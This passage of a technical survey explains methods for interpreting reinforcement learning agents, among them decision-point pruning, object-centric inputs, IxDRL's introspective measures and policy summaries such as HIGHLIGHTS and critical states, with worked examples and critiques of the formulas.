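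One of their Pong machines had a single important decision point, with three possible loops of play. The agent chose between them by reacting to the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. An attention map of the choice marked the ball and the tips of the paddles, which seems sensible but does not reveal this cause. When the researchers removed all but one of the loops, the agent still won 21 points. They repeated this pruning in seven Atari games and could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they removed all 43 and the score stayed at 3,060.

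This means that the original agents did not need the screen, although their actions did depend on it. The Atari games in this experiment were also deterministic, so a memorised sequence of moves works every time. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari, different episodes passed through mostly different states and the machines became hard to analyse.

They also applied the method to agents that receive short vectors. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one machine shrank from six decision points to two, and its rules were easy to follow: push left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then push right. But a short observation does not guarantee a short explanation, since the agent for Lunar Lander, which has to land a spacecraft, kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

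### Training a new agent on objects

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that people can inspect at each step. One part extracts objects, another calculates relations between them, such as distances, and a readable model chooses the action from these relations. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents such an agent for Atari. Its object detector is trained without labels, and its policy is a set of rules.

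Replacing pixels with objects can lower an agent's performance. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared inputs on 13 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 1 is human level. An agent that received pixels scored 0.69. Agents that received each object's position on the screen scored 0.62 with a simple network and 0.54 with a transformer, a network that can compare the objects in a list with one another.

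The researchers then gave positions relative to an anchor, usually the player's own figure:

Δp = p(object) − p(anchor)

In the game Asterix, a cauldron at (3, 9) and a player at (3, 4) differ in position by (0, 5), as do a cauldron at (1, 5) and a player at (1, 0), so the agent can learn one response for both. With relative positions, the simple network scored 0.77 and the transformer 1.10. Shifting the picture on the screen reduced the pixel agent's performance by 88% and that of the transformer with relative positions by about 1%. This supports Sieusahai and Guzdial's explanation for their poor result in Boxing.

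The comparison favours objects in one respect, because Derstroff and colleagues read them from the console's memory and so avoided detection errors. The policy is still a neural network, so nobody can read its decisions directly, but its short input makes it easier to explain, for instance by removing one object at a time. Performance also depends on the choice of anchor. In a game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and only 1.4 with a fixed landmark.

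Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) make part of the policy readable in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. Their system, NEXUS, has a few rules that choose between skills, and each skill is a neural network with its own reward. In Seaquest, the agent surfaces if oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if none is. An earlier system, NUDGE, used rules to choose every movement. In Seaquest, NUDGE needed 16 rules and about 24 checks per decision, while NEXUS needed four rules and three checks.

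Those counts leave out the skills, so the rules explain why the submarine surfaces but not how it steers around a shark. NEXUS equalled or beat neural agents in most of the reported comparisons, but the neural agents also received objects, so these results don't show what is lost by giving up pixels. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand NEXUS agents better.

Every new domain also needs new objects and concepts. Sieusahai and Guzdial expect text, for example, to need its own conversion. Even "left" can mean different things in different games. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a language model to propose definitions, which training then adapts to the game. NEXUS uses a language model to draft rules and rewards from the game's manual, but a person has to check them and adjust the thresholds. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the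 choice of which concepts to keep and gives a bound on the performance of the reduced set.

*Prism* (2026) needs no vocabulary. It sorts a trained agent's internal features into clusters and trains a new policy that receives only the cluster's number. As with the codes of Koul and colleagues, somebody still has to work out what each number stands for.

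## What do an agent's own estimates reveal, whatever it observes?

Explaining a game in terms of objects requires someone to decide what counts as an object. Another approach ignores the content of the observation and uses numbers the agent already produces, such as its action probabilities and estimates of future reward. These numbers have the same form whether the agent acts on images or joint angles. Analysts can use them to find moments when the agent was unsure, expected little reward or made a poor prediction. However, not every learning algorithm provides all of these numbers.

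### Counts and values

Sequeira and Gervasio based their 2020 framework, which they tested on Frogger, on a log of the agent's experience. The program counts how often the agent met each state, n(s), how often it then took each action, n(s,a), and how often each next state followed, n(s,a,s′). These counts give estimated transition probabilities:

P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

If the frog moved north 200 times from one state and 30 of those moves led to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.15. The log also includes the learned action values and state values.

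The simplest use of the log is to find frequent and infrequent situations, which are the states with the highest and lowest n(s). Frequent situations show the agent's routine. An infrequent one may be a place the agent explored too little, a danger it learned to avoid or a rare event, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Execution certainty uses the evenness formula, H(s), with observed action frequencies in place of the policy's probabilities:

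π̂(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)

The result depends on which games are in the log. Suppose an agent visits a state 1,000 times early in training and chooses each of four moves equally often, then visits it 1,000 more times and always moves north. The evenness over the whole log is 0.77, but the trained policy's evenness is 0. Sequeira and Gervasio logged 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games to include situations that had been hard to learn.

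The framework also compares each state's value with the values of the states that have followed it:

- Local minimum: V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every s′ observed after s.
- Local maximum: V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every s′ observed after s.

Any observed move from a minimum leads to a state at least as good, so minima tend to be situations the agent tries to leave, while maxima are situations it tries to reach.

Finally, the framework looks for likely sequences from a minimum to a maximum. It treats states as points on a map and observed transitions as roads, and searches for routes with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

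p = Πₜ π̂(aₜ|sₜ₋₁) P̂(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The accepted manuscript has a sum here, which must be a mistake. Two steps with a probability of 0.9 each would add up to 1.8, which is too large for a probability, whereas their product is 0.81. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up lengths, so it finds the most likely path if each step's length is the negative logarithm of its probability.

When several maxima are within reach, the framework chooses the one with the largest p × V. A maximum worth 4,000 with a path probability of 0.5 scores 2,000, while one worth 5,000 with a probability of 0.3 scores 1,500, so the framework chooses the first. This rule fails when values are negative. A maximum worth −100 scores −90 if its path probability is 0.9 but −10 if it is 0.1, so the rule selects the unlikely path. This probably affected the Frogger agent with the extra river penalty, because that agent never reached a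 lilypad and every other reward in the game is negative.

The table compares the three Frogger agents and includes their mean prediction error, the average of r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a). The error is how far the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs from what the agent predicted.

| Element | Criterion | 60-pixel range | 140-pixel range | Extra river penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
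| Different observations met | None | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Frequent situations | At least 15,000 visits | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Infrequent situations | At most 150 visits | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Certain executions | Evenness of 0.1 or less | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Uncertain executions | Evenness of 0.85 or more | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Local maxima | Formula above | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | Formula above | 4 | 3 | 2 |
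| Mean prediction error | None | 270 | 196 | 30 |

The clearest fault, visible in the maxima, was that the agent with the river penalty had learned to value the near side of the river. It gave its highest value to an observation with water to the north, a car to the south, nothing to the east and the edge of the field to the west. The frog did not face a lilypad in any of this agent's three maxima, though it did in all those of the other two agents. In the maxima of the best agent, the one with the 60-pixel range, the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. The framework can flag this fault automatically, but only if the designer supplies a list of the intended goals.

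The prediction errors are harder to interpret, because the best agent had the largest average error and the worst agent the smallest. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the better agents faced more extreme situations, where one move could bring a very high or very low reward. A large prediction error therefore does not show that an agent is incompetent.

### When observations never repeat

The best Frogger agent took about 576,000 steps in its test games alone and encountered at most 348 different observations, so each occurred more than 1,600 times on average. Stacks of Atari frames and Hopper's 11 continuous readings rarely repeat exactly.

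If every state occurs only once, measures other than frequency are affected too. Each state has one recorded action, so its evenness is 0 and even an agent that moves at random looks perfectly certain. Each state also has only one recorded successor, so it counts as a minimum if the value rises at the next step and as a maximum if the value falls. The search can find only the recorded path.

An analyst could group similar observations before counting, for example with the codes that Koul and colleagues learned. In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio proposed replacing the counts with network outputs. A policy network provides action probabilities, a generative model can predict the next state, and another model can estimate how familiar an input is.

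### Seven measures for deep agents

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) carried out much of this plan. Its toolkit runs a trained agent many times and records each run as a trace. At every time step, it queries the agent's networks and calculates up to seven measures, each meant to lie between −1 and 1.

| Measure | Formula | What a high score means | Learned model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V₀₁ − 1 | The agent expects a high return | State value |
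| Confidence | 1 − 2H | The policy strongly favours few actions | Action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | sin(arctan(100 × dV₀₁/dt)) | The expected return is rising quickly | State value |
| Incongruity | (rₜ + γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁) / reward range | The outcome was better than predicted | State value |
| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 | One action is much more probable than the next | Action probabilities, or action values for another version |
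| Stochasticity | Mean over actions of 1 − 4 × abs(D − 0.5) | The predicted outcome is widely spread | A distribution of returns for each action, or probabilistic models of the environment |
| Familiarity | 1 − (2/K²) Σᵢⱼ d(i, j) | Several predictive models agree | K models of the environment |

V₀₁ is the state value, rescaled so that the lowest value in all the traces is 0 and the highest is 1. H is the evenness of the policy at the current step, p₁ and p₂ are the two largest action probabilities, and abs is the absolute value.

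Rescaling makes the value measure relative to the agent's history. If an agent's estimates range from 0 to 50, an estimate of 40 scores 0.6. A single estimate of 200 would lower the same estimate's score to −0.6. Average scores for different agents are therefore hard to compare. Sequeira and Gervasio intended the measures to use only data available up to the current step, so that the measures could be used to warn an operator while the agent was working. But rescaling needs the range over all traces, so live use would require a range from earlier runs.

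Confidence is 1 minus twice the evenness, so it falls from 1 to −1 as evenness rises from 0 to 1. The Frogger policy that moves north with probability 0.7 has an evenness of 0.68 and therefore a confidence of −0.36. For continuous actions such as Hopper's forces, the toolkit uses the spread of the policy's probability distribution instead of evenness.

Goal conduciveness is the slope of the value estimate over the last few steps. The sine and arctangent in its formula keep it between −1 and 1. A steady rise of 0.01 per step in V₀₁ scores 0.71 and a rise of 0.1 scores 0.995, so the measure separates small changes well but can barely distinguish large ones.

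Incongruity is the prediction error from the Frogger table, calculated at each step from state values. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 10, receives a reward of 1 and then predicts a return of 2 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 1.98 − 10 = −7.02. Dividing by the reward range does not guarantee a score between −1 and 1, because a value estimate adds up many rewards. If single rewards run from 0 to 1, the range is 1 and the score is still −7.02.

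Riskiness is meant to identify moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences. Sequeira and Gervasio say it is best measured by the gap between the highest and lowest action values, but they give a substitute for algorithms that learn only a policy. If a frog has three equally safe moves and one fatal one, a good policy might choose each safe move with probability 0.33 and the fatal one with probability 0.01. The gap in action values would be large, but the two highest probabilities are equal, so the substitute gives the lowest possible score, −1. The substitute therefore misses a situation with one particularly undesirable action, which is the kind Sequeira and Gervasio suggest riskiness may help to find.

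Stochasticity is meant to capture randomness in the environment that more training cannot remove. It requires a learned model that represents this uncertainty. The printed formula is for distributional reinforcement learning, in which the network predicts a probability for each of K possible returns instead of a single average. If cₖ is the probability that the return is no higher than the k-th value, the spread is

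D = 2 / (K − 1) × Σₖ min(cₖ, 1 − cₖ)

D is 0 when one return is certain and 1 when the probability is split equally between the lowest and highest returns. The stochasticity formula peaks at D = 0.5, so three possible returns with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 score 1, while a certain return and an even split between the lowest and highest returns both score −1. As printed, the measure would therefore fail to flag a moment when the agent had equal chances of complete success and complete failure. For models that predict continuous distributions, such as the environment models of Hopper's agent, the toolkit replaces D with another measure of spread.

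### Disagreement in place of visit counts

Familiarity serves the same purpose as n(s) but doesn't require any observation to repeat. It uses K separate networks, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. Where the agent has a lot of experience, all the networks have trained on similar cases and should make similar predictions. Elsewhere, their predictions tend to diverge because each network has to extrapolate from different examples.

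The toolkit measures the distance between every pair of the models' predictions. If the predictions of five models are 0.1 apart on average, the distances over the 20 ordered pairs sum to 20 × 0.1 = 2, and familiarity is 1 − (2/25) × 2 = 0.84. A torso height of 1.2503 metres can therefore count as familiar if the agent has often experienced similar heights, even if that exact reading never occurred.

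The models may agree about a situation the agent has rarely met if its outcome is easy to predict or if they all make the same mistake, so disagreement doesn't always match visit counts. IxDRL also uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude, so the distance would be zero if one model predicted readings exactly twice as large as another's. The familiarity scale is also uneven, because if no distance exceeds 1, the lowest possible score with K models is −1 + 2/K, or −0.6 for five models.

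### Tests on three kinds of observation

Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent for each of three tasks and recorded 1,000 traces of each agent. In the StarCraft II task, the agent commands an army that must destroy the enemy's command centre. It observes three map layers of 192 × 144 cells, or 82,944 values in all. Each layer records one property of the units and buildings.

| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
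|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Four 84×84 grey frames | 11 numbers | Three map layers |
| Learning algorithm | Distributional Q-learning | Model-Based Policy Optimization | V-trace, which learns a policy and a state value |
| Result | Mean reward of 110 (standard deviation 143) | Mean reward of 3,415 (standard deviation 105) | Destroyed the building in 36% of traces |
| Measures unavailable | Familiarity | None | Stochasticity and familiarity |
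| Separate scores per step | 6 | 10 | 13 |

Value, confidence, goal conduciveness, incongruity and riskiness were available in every task. An agent has more than seven scores when it controls several things at once. The Hopper agent has a confidence score for each of its three joints and one for their average. The StarCraft agent gives orders to four types of unit, so it has five confidence scores and five riskiness scores.

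The same toolkit therefore ran on images, sensor readings and map layers. This is better evidence than the Frogger experiment that the toolkit doesn't depend on the kind of observation, though none of the tasks used text.

The average confidence scores are hard to interpret as measures of competence. The Hopper agent performed very well, but its mean confidence was only −0.8. Its confidence rose and fell with each hop. For the foot joint, it rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. An operator who was alerted to every low score would be interrupted during each successful hop.

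For Breakout, Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the scores could sort traces into different kinds of play. Each trace ended when the agent lost a life. They averaged each of the six measures over each trace and grouped traces with similar averages. Fourteen groups scored best on a standard quality measure, but they chose five to better balance the number of groups and their sizes. The table gives averages for each group.

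| Traces | Lives | Score in trace | Steps | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.53 | 11.5 | 248 | Early in the game, with little progress |
| 226 | 3.72 | 318.4 | 2,879 | Early in the game, with good progress |
| 70 | 1.00 | 359.0 | 740 | Breaks through at the sides and destroys the wall from above |
| 190 | 0.33 | 29.3 | 332 | Late in the game, with few bricks left |
| 63 | 2.00 | 37.0 | 166 | Few bricks left, and the ball is lost near the bottom right |

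The groups make sense, and the program found them without using the score or the number of lives, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the groups of 70 and 63 traces, the standard deviation of lives, score and length is zero, so each group appears to contain copies of a single sequence of play. Almost any sensible comparison would put identical traces together. The groups also differ mainly in value and stochasticity. The value estimate is itself a prediction of future score, so it should be low when few bricks remain, however well the agent plays.

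The group of 70 also had the highest stochasticity, although its traces varied little or not at all. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent's moves have no effect while the ball bounces above the wall, so similar-looking situations lead to different rewards. The measure seems to have captured the network's uncertainty about when the ball would hit a brick, rather than randomness in the game.

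Sequeira and Gervasio did not run a user study of IxDRL. They intend the toolkit for experts in reinforcement learning and present the experiments as a first step towards finding out what such measures can reveal. Their earlier study with Frogger videos tested people's understanding, but it used the count-based framework.

### Finding the cause of a score

A drop in confidence shows when something changed, but not which part of the observation caused it. Sequeira and Gervasio needed a second set of tools, designed for StarCraft, to look for causes in that game. A feature extractor turned the game into 529 readable numbers, such as the distance to the command centre and the health of each army. For each of the 13 scores, they trained a set of small decision trees to predict the score from these features, and used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features.

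The value score depended most on how close the agent's army was to the command centre, how healthy the two armies were and whether the agent was attacking the building. In one trace, the agent's confidence in using its Banshee attack aircraft suddenly fell at about step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground units started attacking enemy infantry. Features describing these events had high SHAP shares. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that the Banshees were being drawn into helping the ground units, and proposed retraining the agent to keep its ground units out of such fights. They did not test whether retraining would improve its results.

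This analysis explains the decision trees, not the agent's network. The agent never receives the 529 features, and some of them describe its own orders and movements. A feature may therefore predict low confidence because it describes what the agent did while it was unsure. Sequeira and Gervasio report that most of the tree models predicted well, and they left out goal conduciveness and incongruity, which the models predicted poorly. But they tested the models on random time steps instead of whole traces. Neighbouring steps in a battle are very similar, so the models may have done well partly because they had trained on the steps just before and after the test steps.

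The features also depend on the task, unlike the scores, so a network router or a text agent would need its own feature extractor. An analyst could instead apply a saliency method or Shapley values directly to a score, for example by measuring which input changes reduce confidence. This would keep the explanation closer to the agent, but the rule for removing parts of the input would still depend on the form of the observation.

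### Turning action values into probabilities of success

IxDRL rescales the agent's estimates but still leaves the user with abstract scores. Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, tried to produce a number that a non-expert would understand. They convert each action value into an estimated probability of success:

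P(success) ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q(s,a) / R) + 1

R is the largest reward the agent can obtain in a single step, and the method keeps the result between 0 and 1. An earlier version for tasks with a clear end used the largest total reward instead. The conversion needs no extra training or memory, and it works for any kind of observation as long as the agent learns action values.

Ayala and colleagues trained nine Rainbow agents to play Space Invaders from the usual stacks of four frames, and all nine learned to destroy the alien swarm. Near the end of training, the average action values in the opening position were between 6.85 and 7.15. The formula turned these into probabilities between 0.678 and 0.688.

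A statement such as "firing has a 68% chance of success" is easier to understand than an action value of 7, but it may be misleading. Ayala and colleagues did not compare the probabilities with how often the agents succeeded. The probabilities also depend heavily on R. Those reported match R = 30, the reward for an alien in the top row. But the game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points, and with R = 200 the same action values would give probabilities of about 27%.

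The formula has other problems. It gives a probability of 1 whenever the action value reaches the largest single reward, even though the return may include many rewards. It is undefined for negative action values, which are common in games with penalties. And because the logarithm preserves the order of the actions, the conversion cannot separate moves with almost equal action values. Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that such small differences do little to explain why the agent chose one move over another. They suggest that in the opening position, the agent may be able to complete the task after any first move. They left a user study to future work.

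### Dependence on the learning algorithm

The StarCraft agent lacked two of IxDRL's measures because of its learning algorithm, not because its observations were large. The Hopper agent had all seven because Model-Based Policy Optimization trains several probabilistic models of the environment during learning. For Breakout, distributional Q-learning made it possible to measure stochasticity but provided no predictive models, so the familiarity measure was missing. A method that uses the agent's own estimates can work with any form of observation, but it can only use what the algorithm learned.

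In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio called their framework algorithm-independent because it does not alter how the agent learns. They acknowledged that some of its elements are unavailable if the algorithm does not learn the necessary data. An analyst can compute confidence and the weaker version of riskiness from action probabilities alone, but has none of the agent's estimates if a remote service returns only the chosen action.

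The training algorithm can also change what a confidence score means. Hopper's policy came from Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for completing the task. The policy's low confidence may partly reflect this objective, and another algorithm might produce an equally good policy with much higher confidence. For the same reason, a threshold that works for one agent may not work for another.

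An analyst can train some of the missing models afterwards. Recorded traces are enough to fit a state-value estimate, or several networks that predict the next observation, although predicting an image is much harder than predicting 11 numbers. But these would be the analyst's estimates rather than the agent's. Incongruity would mark moments that the analyst's network failed to predict. Familiarity would depend on the recordings, so a situation the agent had practised thousands of times in training could look new if it never occurred in them.

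## Which moments of behaviour are worth explaining?

Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agents played thousands of test games, far more than anyone would watch. A policy summary is a small set of moments, usually short video clips, chosen to convey how an agent behaves overall. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, describe such summaries as a key capability that AI systems lack. An agent's own estimates can rank its moments whatever the form of the observation, but different rankings pick out different moments. The right one depends on what the viewer wants to know:

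| Question | Useful moments | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| How skilled is the agent? | Those in which a wrong move would be costly | Large gaps between action values |
| Where is it weak? | Rare, uncertain or unpromising situations | Few visits, high entropy or low state value |
| What will it do in other situations? | Those from which a viewer can infer the rest of the policy | Most accurate reconstruction of the policy |
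| How do two agents differ? | Those in which they choose different actions | Disagreements that lead to very different situations |

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a motorway with no interruptions. A clip of this would show viewers little of how the car reacts when another vehicle cuts into its lane. But someone who wants to predict the next hour of driving may learn more from this clip than from one of an emergency.

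Some tools let the user choose the moment. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, which was built for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The user picks a state and asks why the agent takes an action there, why it does not take another, or when it takes a given action. This approach needs no importance score, but the user has to know which states to ask about.

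### Highlights of a game

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects moments in which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own action values. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

If a driver can take either of two city streets and arrive at about the same time, the gap is small. The gap is larger at a motorway exit, because missing the exit causes a long detour. The score comes from earlier work on teaching, in which one agent can advise another only a limited number of times.

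Amir and Amir summarised each of their Ms. Pac-Man agents with five clips from 50 games. The algorithm scores the importance of every state during play. It accepts any state until the summary is full, after which a new state must score higher than the lowest-scoring one in the summary, which it replaces. Each clip has 40 steps: 29 before the chosen state, the state itself and 10 after it. The algorithm then ignores new candidates for about 50 steps to keep the clips from overlapping.

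Choosing clips during the game saves memory and time, but it can miss the most important moment. Suppose the least important saved clip scores 3. The agent reaches a state that scores 4, so the program accepts it. Fifteen steps later, a ghost is beside Pac-Man and the score rises to 10, but the program is still ignoring new candidates and the clip ended five steps earlier. An analyst can avoid this problem by recording all the games first and then sorting the states by importance. Amir and Amir say the algorithm is easy to adapt to recordings.

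Amir and Amir's agents calculated their action values as a weighted sum of seven features, not with a deep network. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) later applied HIGHLIGHTS to deep networks. One group of agents played Ms. Pac-Man from pixels, and another drove on a simulated motorway using a 5×5 table of numbers.

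### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take control from it. They describe critical states as those in which it is very important to take a certain action, and they give two formal definitions. Where action values are available, a state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

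maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/N) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

N is the number of actions and t is a threshold the analyst chooses. The gap is the reward the agent can expect to lose by taking one action at random and then resuming good play.

The other definition needs only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold:

H(π(·|s)) < t

Using low entropy to identify critical states works only if the agent acts unpredictably when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training may produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, even when others are just as good. Its entropy is then zero everywhere, and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, which encourages varied actions.

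Even with this training, they found the definition based on action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, suppose a car's steering commands run from −1 to 1 and the simulator treats anything above 1 as 1. The policy can then reach high entropy by spreading its commands widely above 1, even though the car always makes the same turn.

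The viewer compares the agent's critical states with her own idea of which situations are critical. A self-driving car might treat an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, fail to treat a red light as critical, or correctly treat a situation as critical but choose the wrong action. Huang and colleagues regard any of these as a possible reason not to use the car. If she does use it, she should take control in situations that she considers critical but the car does not treat as such. Failures to treat a situation as critical are the hardest errors to spot, because a short list cannot show every state that the car does treat as critical. If the list contains no red light, the viewer has to judge from the other examples whether the car would treat one as critical.

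### One example, several answers

The rules can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose an agent has three actions and faces three moments. At moment A, two actions are good and one is disastrous. At B, only one action is good. At C, all three are equally good. The entropy in the table is computed from a softmax of the action values at temperature 1, then divided by ln 3 so that it ranges from 0 to 1. For moment A, the softmax probabilities are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003.

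| Rule | A: values 10, 9, 0 | B: values 6, 1, 1 | C: values 4, 4, 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between best and worst | 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
| Largest gap between best and second best | 1 | 5 | 0 | B |
| Largest gap between best and mean | 3.67 | 3.33 | 0 | A |
| Lowest entropy | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1 | B |
| Highest entropy | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1 | C |
| Lowest state value | 10 | 6 | 4 | C |

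HIGHLIGHTS chooses A because one action at A would be disastrous. But an agent can do well there without much skill, since two of the three actions are good. B is a better test of whether the agent can find the one right action. Comparing the best action with the mean takes all the actions into account, and here it favours A only narrowly.

Entropy also depends on the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. At temperature 10, the entropy is 0.93 for A and 0.97 for B, so the lowest-entropy rule switches from B to A. Dividing all the rewards by 10 would have the same effect without changing which action is best.

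Redundant actions also affect the gap between action values. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, but the game converts each diagonal move into one of the four ordinary directions. Septon and colleagues found that their agents often ignored the redundant actions and always gave them low values. Adding an ignored action with a value of −6 to moment C would raise the gap between best and worst from 0 to 10, as large as the gap at A. Septon and colleagues therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions for Ms. Pac-Man, and kept the original formula for the motorway, where the agent had five distinct actions. This works only if the redundant action has a low value. If it were an exact copy of the best action at moment B, the values would be 6, 6, 1 and 1, and the gap between the top two would be zero.

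Every gap-based rule can miss a serious weakness. If ghosts have surrounded Pac-Man and every move has a value of −10, all three gaps are zero. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it entered the trap, but its values may not have shown the danger then. A low state value would identify the trapped position, and the steps before it might show how the agent got there.

An analyst looking for weaknesses can also use Sequeira and Gervasio's rare, uncertain and low-value moments. Their search for high entropy is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' rule, and it would also pick out moment C, where the choice doesn't matter. Checking the action values can help separate moments like C from real uncertainty, if those values are accurate.

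### Avoiding near-identical clips

The highest-scoring moments may all show the same kind of event, such as a narrow escape from a ghost. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, rather than the least important one. The new state replaces that similar state only if it scores higher.

Suppose a full summary contains two ghost chases with scores of 10 and 9 and a power pill with a score of 4. When the agent meets another ghost chase with a score of 8, the basic algorithm replaces the power pill with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new chase with the most similar one in the summary and rejects it because its score is lower, so the power pill stays.

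HIGHLIGHTS-DIV preserves variety only if the summary already has some. If all the clips show ghost chases with scores of 8 to 10, a power pill clip with a score of 4 cannot be added, because the clip most similar to it is still a ghost chase with a higher score.

Huang and colleagues avoided this by grouping similar states before choosing which to show. They recorded 10,000 steps of driving for each policy, kept the 10% with the highest critical-state scores and sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters. The summary showed the highest-scoring state from each cluster. An unusual state in the top 10% could therefore appear in the summary even if hundreds of other states, all similar to one another, had higher scores.

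Sequeira and Gervasio's rule keeps highlights far apart. When a summary already has k highlights and the program finds another candidate, it considers every way of dropping one of the k + 1. It keeps the set with the largest value of

max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where d is the distance between two highlights, from 0 to 1. Suppose a summary has room for three highlights, and four candidates lie along a line at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Dropping the candidate at 0.1 leaves a largest distance of 1 and a smallest distance of 0.5, so the product is 0.5. Dropping the one at 0 gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the other two options give 0.1 or less. The program therefore drops the candidate at 0.1. The formula ignores importance, so a highlight that only just qualified can replace a much more important one if it is further from the rest.

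All three methods need a measure of similarity, which may depend on the form of the observation. Amir and Amir suggest the straight-line distance between lists of features. For Hopper, this again requires a common scale for angles and speeds. For images, a change in the background may affect the distance more than the position of a small but deadly enemy. Huang and colleagues used the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, which is a list of numbers for any kind of observation. Sequeira and Gervasio also allow the time between two moments as a measure. This requires no observation, but moments far apart in time may still look the same.

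The viewer also needs to know which part of a clip matters. Sequeira and Gervasio put the chosen moment in the middle of the clip. They added fades at the start and end because, in a fast game, users sometimes could not tell which behaviour the clip was meant to highlight.

### Moments that help a viewer predict the rest

A summary of emergencies may be a poor guide to what an agent does the rest of the time. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose moments by how well an observer could use them to reconstruct the whole policy. Their method searches for a set T of k states, each with the agent's action, that gives the largest value of

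ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

M is a model of how the observer reasons, π̂ is the policy the observer infers from T, and ρ measures how similar π̂ is to the agent's real policy π. In this approach, a moment's importance depends on what the other moments already show.

Lage and colleagues tried two models of the observer. In the imitation model, the observer expects the agent to act as it did in similar states. The program builds the summary one moment at a time, always adding the moment that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for the remaining states. With 10,000 recorded states, testing every candidate against every other state takes about 100 million predictions for each moment added.

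In the other model, the observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to the rewards that would explain them. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and expect three pills and one encounter with a ghost, or go right and expect two pills and no ghost. If p is the value of a pill and g is the negative value of an encounter, choosing left implies that

3p + g ≥ 2p, and therefore p + g ≥ 0

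The observer can conclude that this agent values one pill at least as much as avoiding an encounter. Another clip showing the same trade-off would add no new information. The program looks for the smallest set of clips that covers all such conclusions.

The researchers tested both models with simulated observers in a 9×9 gridworld, a small Pac-Man maze and a simulator of HIV treatment. Summaries usually worked best when the program that made them used the same model as the observer. When they matched, the imitation model predicted more actions correctly in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, but the reward model did better in the gridworld. The designer of a summary therefore has to guess how the viewer will reason, and a wrong guess can make the summary less useful.

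With large observations, this approach is harder to apply than a simple importance score. The imitation model needs a measure of similarity between states, and the reward model needs features that explain the agent's goals. Lage and colleagues used test environments with small sets of features, and they had to divide the continuous HIV readings into categories. For an agent that plays from pixels, the images would first have to be converted, for example into lists of objects.

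### Moments when two agents disagree

Separate summaries may not help a person choose between two agents. Two competent Frogger agents may both rank the same jumps as most important and perform them equally well, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situations.

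*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) looks for states in which two agents choose different actions. Its algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent, the leader, control the game and checks at each step which action the other would choose. When they disagree, the algorithm saves the game and lets the second agent play for a few steps. It then restores the saved game and continues with the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because each tends to reach different parts of the game.

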